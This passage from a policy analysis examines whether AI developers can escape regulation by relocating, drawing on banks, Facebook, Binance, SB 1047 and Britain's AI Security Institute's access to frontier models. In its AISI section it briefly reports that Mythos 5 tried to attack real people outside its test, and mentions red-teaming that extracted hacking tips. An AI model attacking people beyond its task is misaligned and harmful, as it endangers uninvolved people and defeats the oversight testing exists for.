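Britain would have more power if a foreign company tried to buy an independent British developer. Ministers could approve the sale on conditions, such as keeping certain research in Britain or preserving the government's access to particular models. They would have to justify each condition on grounds of national security, so they could not use the act to protect jobs or prestige. Their leverage would be greatest before the deal closed. Meta took months to separate itself from Manus, which had only about a hundred employees, and a larger company might be much harder to separate from its buyer.

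### Moving assets and moving people

Governments can hold on to assets more easily than people, because assets have an owner and a location, even if that location is only a bank's records. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. The United States and Britain have ratified it. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and its authorities routinely stop people under investigation from leaving.

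The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the president to block transactions that are an ordinary part of travel, such as buying a plane ticket. US export rules on Americans' work abroad do not stop an engineer from taking an ordinary job at a French AI laboratory. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that would keep employees from joining a competitor.

The law is stricter about what departing employees take with them. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and software while secretly working with Chinese companies. They accused him of uploading confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors would have found it much harder to build a case on what he remembered.

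One of Woodruff's readers therefore suggested that the company's staff might move abroad "without the company". Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the French developer Mistral, which recruits from American laboratories without objection from Washington. Woodruff agreed that staff could move this way, but said they would lack the model weights, money and chips to catch up. He also thought a mass departure would provoke a stronger political reaction than a gradual one.

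The industry's history partly supports the idea that people who leave an AI company can carry much of what matters in their heads. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI without its model weights, and about two years later they released a model that could compete with OpenAI's. But they stayed in the United States and had access to American capital and compute. Mistral's founders had similar experience but less capital and compute, and their models have generally trailed the best American ones.

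RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, points out that an AI company's sensitive asset is its capacity to do research, which includes its scientists and engineers. China's June regulation reflects this by treating work abroad as a possible transfer of technology. But it applies to companies and residents that invest overseas, and an engineer who resigns and takes a job abroad may not be investing in anything. The authorities would have to restrict her travel to stop her.

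Suppose country B learned that Pellam was preparing to leave. B could freeze Pellam's accounts and block the export of its weights and of any chips in the country. If fifty of Pellam's best engineers then resigned and joined a new company overseas, B could prosecute any who took files but would have no ordinary way to bring the others back. It also couldn't recall weights that Pellam had already published, or force investors to build their next data center in B. The chips and models B kept would be out of date within a few years, and by then the engineers might have trained a better model overseas.

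## What did earlier relocations, and threats to relocate, achieve?

Country B could keep Pellam's chips and money but not its engineers. A government in that position may prefer to soften its rules before anyone resigns, and companies know this. Banks, social networks and cryptocurrency exchanges have all moved part of their business to avoid regulation, and some of these cases are old enough that we know how they ended.

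### Why rules can move down or up

Governments sometimes change their rules to attract or keep businesses, a practice economists call regulatory competition. American company law is the classic example. New Jersey loosened its law in the 1890s, and large companies incorporated there, paying the state fees. When the state tightened the law in 1913, companies began to choose Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the changes within a few years but never won the business back. Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1933 that the states had run a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Delaware's defenders answer that investors pay less for shares if the law lets managers cheat them, so states also have a reason to offer laws that protect investors.

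This kind of competition lowers standards most easily when a company can move cheaply and the old rules stop applying once it leaves. Changing where a company is incorporated can meet both conditions. Rules on what a company sells are harder to escape, because its customers stay where they are.

In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) explained how strict rules can spread instead. A foreign company has to meet the EU's standards to sell there, and it may then find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. People in Canada would then get the European version even though their government never required it. This happens only if the market is too large to abandon and a second version would cost too much. Bradford argued that only the EU had this kind of influence across many areas of law.

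*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the theory to AI developers. In its model, a company first decides whether to stay in the strict market and then whether to sell one version of its product or two. Selling one version is cheaper if the lost sales and higher running costs from following the strict rules in other markets come to less than the cost of a second version.

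Suppose country D is a large market and Pellam earns €16 billion a year elsewhere. D requires a change to how Pellam trains its models, and selling the changed model in other countries would cost €200 million a year. Training and testing a separate model for those countries would cost €500 million, so Pellam sells the changed one everywhere. If D requires only an on-screen notice, a second version costs almost nothing, and Pellam will probably show the notice only in D.

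Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to have the most influence abroad where its rules affected the early stages of a model's development. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market, and thought this was enough to keep most large companies there. They also expected some companies to release products later in Europe, as Meta and others later did with some of their models.

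The theory has mixed support from other industries. European chemical rules spread widely because chemical companies sell around the world, but rules for metals did not, because that industry is mostly regional. For privacy, Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding from a Princeton senior thesis that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the European rights to delete their data and take it elsewhere. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from student work.

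### Where banks sent their money

Most evidence on regulatory arbitrage comes from individual cases, but some large studies cover banks. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked the loans and investments that banks from 26 mostly rich countries held in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They used three surveys of regulators to measure how strict each country's rules were, then tested whether strictness predicted the yearly growth in those holdings, which averaged 2.9%.

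Banks moved money to countries with lighter rules. Other things being equal, holdings in the country with the fewest limits on banks' activities grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than holdings in the country with the most. Over ten years, the difference would be about 25%. Banks also tended to move money from countries with powerful supervisors to countries with weaker ones.

The researchers found a similar pattern in where 301 large banks had set up branches and subsidiaries. When limits on banks' activities at home were one standard deviation stricter, a bank was about 6% to 10% more likely to have a foreign subsidiary. When the host country's limits were stricter by the same amount, a bank was about 4% to 8% less likely to have a subsidiary there.

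Houston and colleagues acknowledge that money arriving or leaving might cause governments to change their rules, rather than the other way around. They tried to rule this out statistically, using traits that help predict a country's regulations, such as its latitude and ethnic makeup. But these traits could also affect lending in other ways, so some doubt remains.

Light rules had much stronger effects in countries with advanced economies and good legal protection for property and lenders. The study concluded that lax regulation alone does not attract large amounts of capital.

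Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, studied 916 international bank takeovers and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets' countries. Karolyi thinks some forms of regulatory arbitrage are not a cause for concern. For example, a buyer from a strict country may bring better risk management.

The banks in these studies generally did not have to move their headquarters, so the results are better evidence of where companies expand than of whether they relocate. For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent to this kind of expansion is choosing a site for its next laboratory or data center.

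Governments compete for AI companies with more than AI law. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) includes privacy and intellectual property rules among the tools governments use. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018, and Singapore in 2021, to make it easier to train models on protected works. No frontier developer is known to have moved its main training from the United States to either country. As with the banks, a favorable rule was apparently not enough without the other things companies needed, above all compute.

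### Facebook's 1.5 billion users

In 2018 Facebook moved most of its users away from European law without moving an office. All users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with Facebook's Irish company, which was set up in 2008 and benefited from Ireland's low taxes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was due to take effect that May. It covers companies established in the EU even when the people whose data they handle live elsewhere, so a user in Kenya would have had GDPR rights against Facebook Ireland.

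Facebook confirmed in April that it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*. Its 370 million European users stayed with the Irish company. LinkedIn made a similar change. Facebook was still trying to hire more than 100 people in Ireland, and an Irish official knew of no plan to shrink its presence there.

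Facebook promised the same privacy protections everywhere, and said it was changing the contracts because EU law required specific legal wording. But the affected users could no longer complain to Ireland's regulator or sue in Irish courts. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told Reuters that Facebook would have more freedom in handling these users' data, including their browsing history.

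Facebook's maximum fine under the GDPR stayed at 4% of worldwide revenue because it still had European users. The company mainly reduced the number of people whose treatment could lead to a fine. The episode also shows a limit of the Brussels effect. A company can give everyone the European privacy settings but give only Europeans the right to enforce them, so it can change the settings for everyone else at any time.

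No European regulator reversed the transfer, but some of the users' own governments began regulating Facebook themselves. Brazil's data protection law took effect in 2020 and covers foreign companies that serve people there. In July 2024 Brazil's regulator ordered Meta, Facebook's parent, to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the ban about two months later, after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier for them to object. The transfer therefore freed Facebook from modern privacy regulation for little more than two years in Brazil, and for longer in countries that were slower to pass such laws.

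### How other regulators overruled Ireland

Ireland's regulator still took the lead in overseeing Facebook's services for European users, because the company had its main European office in Dublin. Apple, Google, Microsoft and TikTok also had their main European offices in Ireland. Critics accused the regulator of being too slow and too lenient with companies that were very important to the country's economy.

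The GDPR gives other countries a way to respond. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned, who can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute by a vote that the lead regulator has to follow.

The board made Ireland increase several fines. In December 2020 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp, another Meta company, up to €50 million for not telling users enough about how it used their data. The final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million. In a case about advertising on Facebook and Instagram, Ireland accepted Meta's main legal argument and proposed fines of up to €59 million in total. The board rejected the argument, and in January 2023 Ireland fined Meta €390 million. Four months later, Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data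 to the United States, although it had proposed no fine.

Meta therefore did not escape large fines by having its European office in Ireland, but it probably gained time. The complaints in the advertising case were filed the day the GDPR took effect, and the decision took more than four and a half years, during which Meta kept earning money from the disputed advertising. The board could increase a fine, but it had to wait for Ireland's draft decision.

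OpenAI's case shows why an AI company might want a lead regulator. In March 2023 OpenAI had no main office in the EU, so Italy's regulator could act alone, and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. In February 2024 it made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, which gave Ireland's regulator the leading role.

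Ireland has not been especially lenient with AI companies since then. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' posts and took X to court over the data used to train Grok. Companies that choose a regulator for its reputation for leniency therefore cannot count on it staying lenient.

### Crypto companies leave New York

In June 2015 New York's financial regulator introduced the BitLicense, a license for businesses dealing in cryptocurrency. Applicants had to check customers' identities, keep detailed records and get approval for major new products. Several companies, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, stopped serving New Yorkers that summer.

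Companies mostly withdrew their services rather than moving offices. Kraken had its headquarters in San Francisco, so it gave up its New York customers. It complained that the license would cost more than the New York market was worth, and Pellam would leave a small country for the same reason. Although New York is a financial center, by that measure it was a small market for a young crypto company.

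New York kept the rule. Larger companies such as Coinbase obtained licenses, and in 2020 the regulator made entry easier for newcomers by letting them operate under a conditional license with an approved partner. The departures did not deter California, where Kraken was based, from passing its own licensing law in 2023.

Companies that really left New York escaped the license. Kraken still did not accept New York residents in 2025, ten years after leaving. But the state's attorney general accused Bitfinex of continuing to serve some New York traders, and in 2021 Bitfinex and its sister company Tether agreed to pay $18.5 million and stop doing business with New Yorkers.

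### Binance's missing headquarters

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, went further and claimed to have no headquarters. According to *Binance has been proudly nomadic for years* (Weiss, 2025), it started in Hong Kong in 2017, but China banned cryptocurrency trading weeks later and the company moved. It then avoided naming a permanent base. "Wherever I sit is going to be the Binance office," its founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said in 2020.

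Binance did, however, have American customers. In 2019 it announced that it would block them and opened a separate American exchange. It then worked to keep its most valuable American customers on the main exchange, as it later admitted in court documents. Executives planned to help these customers open new accounts in the names of offshore companies. Staff also called some of them and encouraged them to provide information suggesting they were outside the United States. Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* (2023).

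In March 2023 the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2023), sued Binance, alleging that it had deliberately structured its companies and transactions to avoid registration. The crypto industry had long warned that aggressive enforcement would drive it to places such as the Bahamas or Dubai. Fortune (2023) called this "tired rhetoric" that bankers had used for years, and argued that Binance showed the danger of letting crypto companies operate beyond US control.

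Binance pleaded guilty that November to offenses involving money laundering controls, unlicensed money transfers and US sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept an independent monitor for three years. Zhao also pleaded guilty and resigned. He had been living in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to enter his plea. He served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

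American prosecutors did not need to establish where Binance was based. The deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, summed up their position as "if you serve U.S. customers, you must obey U.S. law". Unlike Clearview in Europe, Binance had a great deal to lose in the country punishing it.

Binance had avoided US rules for about six years. Its penalty was about 2.7 times its profit from American users, so on those figures alone, breaking the law would have paid only if Binance had a better than 63% chance of escaping punishment. But those figures leave out how American users helped Binance grow. Their presence made it easier for everyone else to trade there, and Binance had become the world's largest crypto exchange by the time it was caught.

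Binance eventually decided that it needed a base, and in December 2025 it announced licenses for three businesses in Abu Dhabi's financial zone. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, would not call the city its headquarters, but said that regulators cared more about where Binance was regulated. After hackers stole about $6.3 billion from it in October 2026, Binance went to an Abu Dhabi court and won an order freezing assets, reportedly one of the largest ever made (Nagraj, 2026, *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction 'one of largest freezing orders ever made'*). A court might have helped a company based elsewhere, but a large financial business can clearly benefit from a legal system, even if it also has reasons to avoid one.

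Doubts about the oversight of Binance have continued since the guilty plea. In June 2026 a group of Democratic senators asked the Treasury and the Justice Department how they were supervising the company, after reports that people had used it to evade sanctions on Iran (Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*).

### OpenAI's threat to leave the EU

AI companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He worried that the law would classify models such as GPT-4 as "high-risk" systems, which face demanding requirements. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the act, responded that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman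 wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted on that point, as the final act does not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk. However, OpenAI had been asking officials for this since 2022, well before Altman's threat. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the lobbying as an attempt to water down the act. The final text also gave developers of general-purpose models duties that the Commission's first draft, from 2021, did not contain.

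European companies may have had more influence because their governments wanted them to succeed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products, partly out of concern for Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. The three governments got only part of what they wanted, but they came closer to stopping the rules than Altman had.

OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Meta refused to sign the code but did not leave the EU either.

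### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state could have sued developers who broke these rules if serious harm followed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

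The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. He was right about the text, so to escape the bill a developer would also have had to give up its Californian customers, and few could afford to. Individual engineers could still have moved, but they would have had little reason to, since the duties fell on companies.

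Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objection was that the bill focused on the largest models and ignored how developers used them. Members of Congress, investors and open-source developers had also lobbied against it. The warnings about relocation may have helped to defeat the bill, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the rest of the campaign.

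A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies more on disclosure than SB 1047 and has smaller penalties. It applies to developers wherever they are based, and no leading developer has left California because of it. OpenAI promised to stay in the state when it needed the attorney general's approval for its restructuring. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move X's headquarters to Texas, but he blamed a law about schools and gender identity, and he supported SB 1047.

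The companies' record since then suggests that when a company threatens to leave, legislators should ask whether the rule would still apply after the move and what the company would have to give up to escape it. The record does not prove that the companies were bluffing about SB 1047, because California never adopted the stricter law.

### Why American laboratories are growing in London

While companies were warning that regulation would drive them away, several were expanding into other countries. AI companies leased 130,000 square feet of London offices in 2024 and 211,000 in 2025, according to Constantin. They leased another 565,000 in the first four months of 2026. Anthropic took space for 800 people, about four times its London staff at the time, and OpenAI opened its first permanent office in the UK. The square footage covers AI companies of all kinds, and Anthropic may not fill its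 space.

The property developer British Land attributes the growth to talent. It rents out offices, so it has an interest in promoting London, but the explanation is plausible. DeepMind had spent more than a decade attracting researchers to the city, and its competitors can now hire them without asking them to move. American immigration policy may have helped too. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists.

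Light regulation is another possible reason, since Britain still had no law on frontier models at the end of 2025. But a company with a London office is still subject to the EU AI Act if it sells its models in France, and to SB 53 if it is a large developer doing business in California. OpenAI and Anthropic have also opened offices inside the EU, where the rules are stricter. British copyright law is arguably less favorable to training than American law, although that matters little if the researchers work in London but the training happens in the United States.

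Britain has a rich economy and reliable courts, like the countries where Houston and colleagues found the strongest response to light rules. The leases alone cannot show how much Britain's approach to AI influenced the companies. A better test would be whether they kept hiring there after Britain passed a frontier AI law. If they did, talent would look like the main reason they expanded there.

The expansion also gives the companies more to threaten Britain with. Anthropic could hardly have alarmed a minister in 2023 by threatening to close its London office, but it could with 800 jobs there.

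### Moving chips and power

A frontier developer needs far more equipment than Facebook did to change its contracts or Binance did to change its address, so Bitcoin miners are a closer comparison. Miners run specialized chips around the clock to earn new coins, and electricity is their largest running cost.

China had 44% of the world's bitcoin mining in May 2021, according to estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. That month the government began a crackdown, and by July the recorded share was close to zero. Miners shipped many of their machines to the United States and Kazakhstan. The network's total computing power fell by about half but recovered by the end of the year.

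The miners were still subject to governments after they moved. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity, and in January 2022 its grid operator cut off the miners' power. By then China's recorded share of mining had risen back to about a fifth, which suggests that many miners had gone into hiding or had never left.

Even a business that depends heavily on chips and power can therefore relocate within months, but a frontier developer would find it much harder. Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently and need only a slow internet connection, so their owners can put them in a shed near a power station. Chips that train a large model together need very fast connections and elaborate cooling. They are also subject to US export controls, and developers often rent them from companies that don't intend to move.

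The contracts are as easy to change as they were in 2018. Pellam could transfer its contracts with customers in D to a subsidiary in another country next month, without moving any chips. As with Facebook, this would affect which regulator handles a complaint and which courts the customers can use, but D could still apply its own rules to what Pellam sells there.

An AI developer would find it hard to operate without a headquarters, as Binance did for years. It might refuse to name its home, but officials could still find its data centers and the cloud companies that own them. A Chinese or American developer would also have trouble persuading its own government that it had no home country.

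Threats to leave will probably change in form. Pellam is unlikely to abandon a working data center over a safety law, but it can build or rent the next one in another country without announcing a departure. The host government may not notice the loss for two or three years, and by then it would struggle to tell whether its safety law, electricity prices or planning rules had caused it.

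## What happens to a host country's safety institute when decisions are made elsewhere?

A host country's safety institute can lose access to models much faster than the country can lose data centers, because a developer only has to release a new model without sending it to the institute first. Britain's AISI, the best-documented example, depends on developers whose parent companies are abroad, and some of those developers have released models it had not tested.

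### How AISI gets models to test

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Sunak announced the institute that November. Leading developers have since voluntarily let it test many of their models before release. Testing can show AISI's researchers what a model does, but developers do not tell them how they train their models, and the researchers often cannot find out why a model behaves as it does.

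Developers cooperate partly because AISI is good at the work. In May 2026 it had about 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. One team tries to get dangerous answers out of models and reports the weaknesses to the developer. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. Staff with security clearances can also compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that most of a developer's own testers can't see.

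AISI has more access to models than an ordinary customer does. In August 2026 it described itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can turn off the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. With only a normal account, it would be testing the filters and the model together, and could not easily tell what an attacker who got past the filters could do.

The institute's expertise depends on people who could earn far more elsewhere. It pays staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. The chance to study unreleased models is probably part of the attraction, so an institute that lost access to them might also lose staff.

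### The agreement with Google DeepMind

The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, 2025) put some of Britain's arrangements with the company in writing in December 2025. The agreement is with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI. Most of it concerns public services and scientific research. On security, Google DeepMind agrees to exchange more technical information with AISI and to give it "priority technical access to its frontier models".

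The agreement is "voluntary, not legally binding", and lasts 36 months, until about December 2028. It does not define priority, set a deadline for access or mention testing before release. Google could give AISI a model the day after launch, ahead of other outside researchers, and plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, signed the agreement for Britain, and Demis Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis worked in London, but the other party was Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. The agreement therefore stayed in force with the same company when Google moved control of its AI work to California in August 2026.

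Google's non-binding promise may be worth less now that the man who signed it no longer has the final say over Google's models. Britain can't sue Google for breaking it, so a lot depends on whether the people in charge feel bound by it.

Google DeepMind and AISI also announced a separate research agreement. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company offered to share models, data and ideas for joint work. The topics include monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and AI's effects on users' wellbeing and the economy. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also promises joint publications. Researchers in London can continue this kind of work no matter who sets the release dates, as long as headquarters lets them share the models.

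### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, while Hassabis was running DeepMind from London. Google did not give the model to AISI before the release.

At an international summit in 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, had helped test them. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

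In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also objected that Google would not confirm whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company's models undergo checks by AISI and others, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But Google told Time that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release. The statement to Fortune was accurate if tests after release count, though most readers would have taken it to mean that AISI had tested the model before release.

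Google called the March version a preview. If the release means the final version only, AISI may have had the model in time. The lawmakers asked Google to close this gap by defining deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. That definition is better for safety, because people can misuse a preview as easily as a final version.

### British access during the June 2026 order

The US export order of June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no exception for allies or for safety testing, so Anthropic would have needed a license to give AISI either model.

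The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain losing tools they had built into their work. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, complained more broadly that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain".

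The Telegraph reported that Downing Street spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain, and that a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance". The British government denied asking for an exemption. The two accounts may be compatible, since British officials could have pressed for access to be restored without formally requesting special treatment, but the public record does not show what they asked for.

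City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that US officials expected to lift the restrictions for everyone or not at all. They lifted them for everyone on June 30, so the episode did not show whether Britain could get an exception to a US order.

AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July 28, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The incident shows that AISI had access to the model, with its filters off, within a month of the order's end. But it does not show that AISI had access before release, because Anthropic had launched the model in June.

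### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

In July the Trump administration began to decide which companies and organizations could use the newest American models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC. An official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, ChinaTechNews, 2026, a repost of CNBC's report). The official may have been correct about formal approvals, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, describes a shift of power from the companies to the government.

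Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and offered it only to approved partners. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to AISI before the launch, although comparable US organizations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist.

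The Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a developer had kept from AISI before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as a first for Anthropic's models. ITPro's claim is safer to rely on, because Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro without AISI's tests.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access, but did not explain why it had left AISI out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that AISI had recently published unflattering findings about Mythos 5, but that Anthropic had not linked them to the exclusion. The British government avoided criticizing the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic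 and had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

A better explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies" and because this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

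The timing is still unclear. Mythos 5.1 came out three weeks before the request became public, and Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, which is odd if the policy already covered every new model. Perhaps US officials had finished testing Astra, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the next models affected as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22.

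Some reports called the request an order, but no legal order is publicly known. A developer would still have found it hard to refuse, because the Commerce Department could have issued another order like the one in June.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed course and developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Narayan for the change. The minister said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that "when you’re reliant on someone else’s technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about permanence, as quoted in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models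 before release* (Stan, 2026).

AISI published test results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on December 1. Two days later a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, told Parliament that AISI had strong relationships with developers, "including Anthropic", and was still testing the most capable models before deployment. His answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), did not name the models.

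### Does having the leadership nearby buy access?

AISI got Gemini 2.5 Pro late, even though Google DeepMind's chief executive lived in London, had attended the meeting that led to AISI and supported government testing. OpenAI, run from San Francisco, gave AISI GPT-6 Astra before its release. In April 2026 AISI was also the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

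A few releases can't rule out a smaller effect. Isaac and Larter say that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI to test its most capable models since November 2023, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been an exception. AISI keeps much of its research private, and outsiders cannot count how many models each company gave it on time.

The cases suggest that the US government's attitude matters more than where executives live. Anthropic gave AISI access in April but not in September, after US policy had changed. Its headquarters were in the same city both times.

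Google's leadership shift could still matter the next time the White House makes such a request. A chief executive in London might have argued harder for AISI or warned British ministers sooner, but his employer would have been just as exposed to American pressure. Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI regained in October, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google did withhold models in September, it did so despite having a large laboratory in London.

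### How other countries' institutes compare

AISI's counterparts have quite different legal powers, and those with more power do not always get models sooner.

| Body | Power to compel developers | Access to new models |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | None | Voluntary, often before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None of its own | Voluntary, but the White House has asked for first review |
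| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access, and impose fines | Legal powers cover models on the EU market |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary |

CAISI is small. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British government has backed AISI with £360 million, though that probably covers several years. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US government review their models before release. CAISI can't force a developer to take part, but a company thinking of refusing would have to consider that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

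The EU has the strongest legal powers over models, but they do little to help officials get access to a model that is not on sale in Europe. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, negotiated for months before it began testing Mythos 5 in September. AISI had been using the model since July at the latest. Bloomberg reported that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1.

Singapore based its institute at a university and Japan based its own in a government technology agency. Both institutes work mainly on research, testing methods and guidance. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with the Japanese institute in October 2025, but neither institute received Mythos Preview the following April. Singapore has become a popular base for AI companies, including Manus, but it has not received the kind of early access that Britain has.

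AISI's skill and its long relationship with developers are a more likely explanation for its lead than law or location. The Star reports that other governments have begun to copy the institute. If they succeed, more institutes will ask developers for access to the same models, and developers may want to work with only one or two.

### Will AISI's advantage last?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organization, called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come" and wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

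The Next Web's article on Mythos 5.1 countered that withholding one model from AISI might be a single decision rather than a policy, since OpenAI had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's next launch would show which it was. Two weeks later, reports suggested that AISI would not get Opus 5.5 until the US had tested it, which supported McBride's forecast. The October reversal was evidence against it, and is the best evidence so far that British lobbying can work. But his forecast covers two years, and the White House has changed its policy twice within a few months, so it could do so again. Chatham House had already called the US approach "volatile" in July.

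Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. That capacity is a reason to expect the access to continue, because the United States benefits from tests it would otherwise have to pay for. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. According to AISI, they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026.

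Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. On the American side, the lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less heavily. The White House gave no sign that it had speech regulation in mind, since its official cited only the security of American systems.

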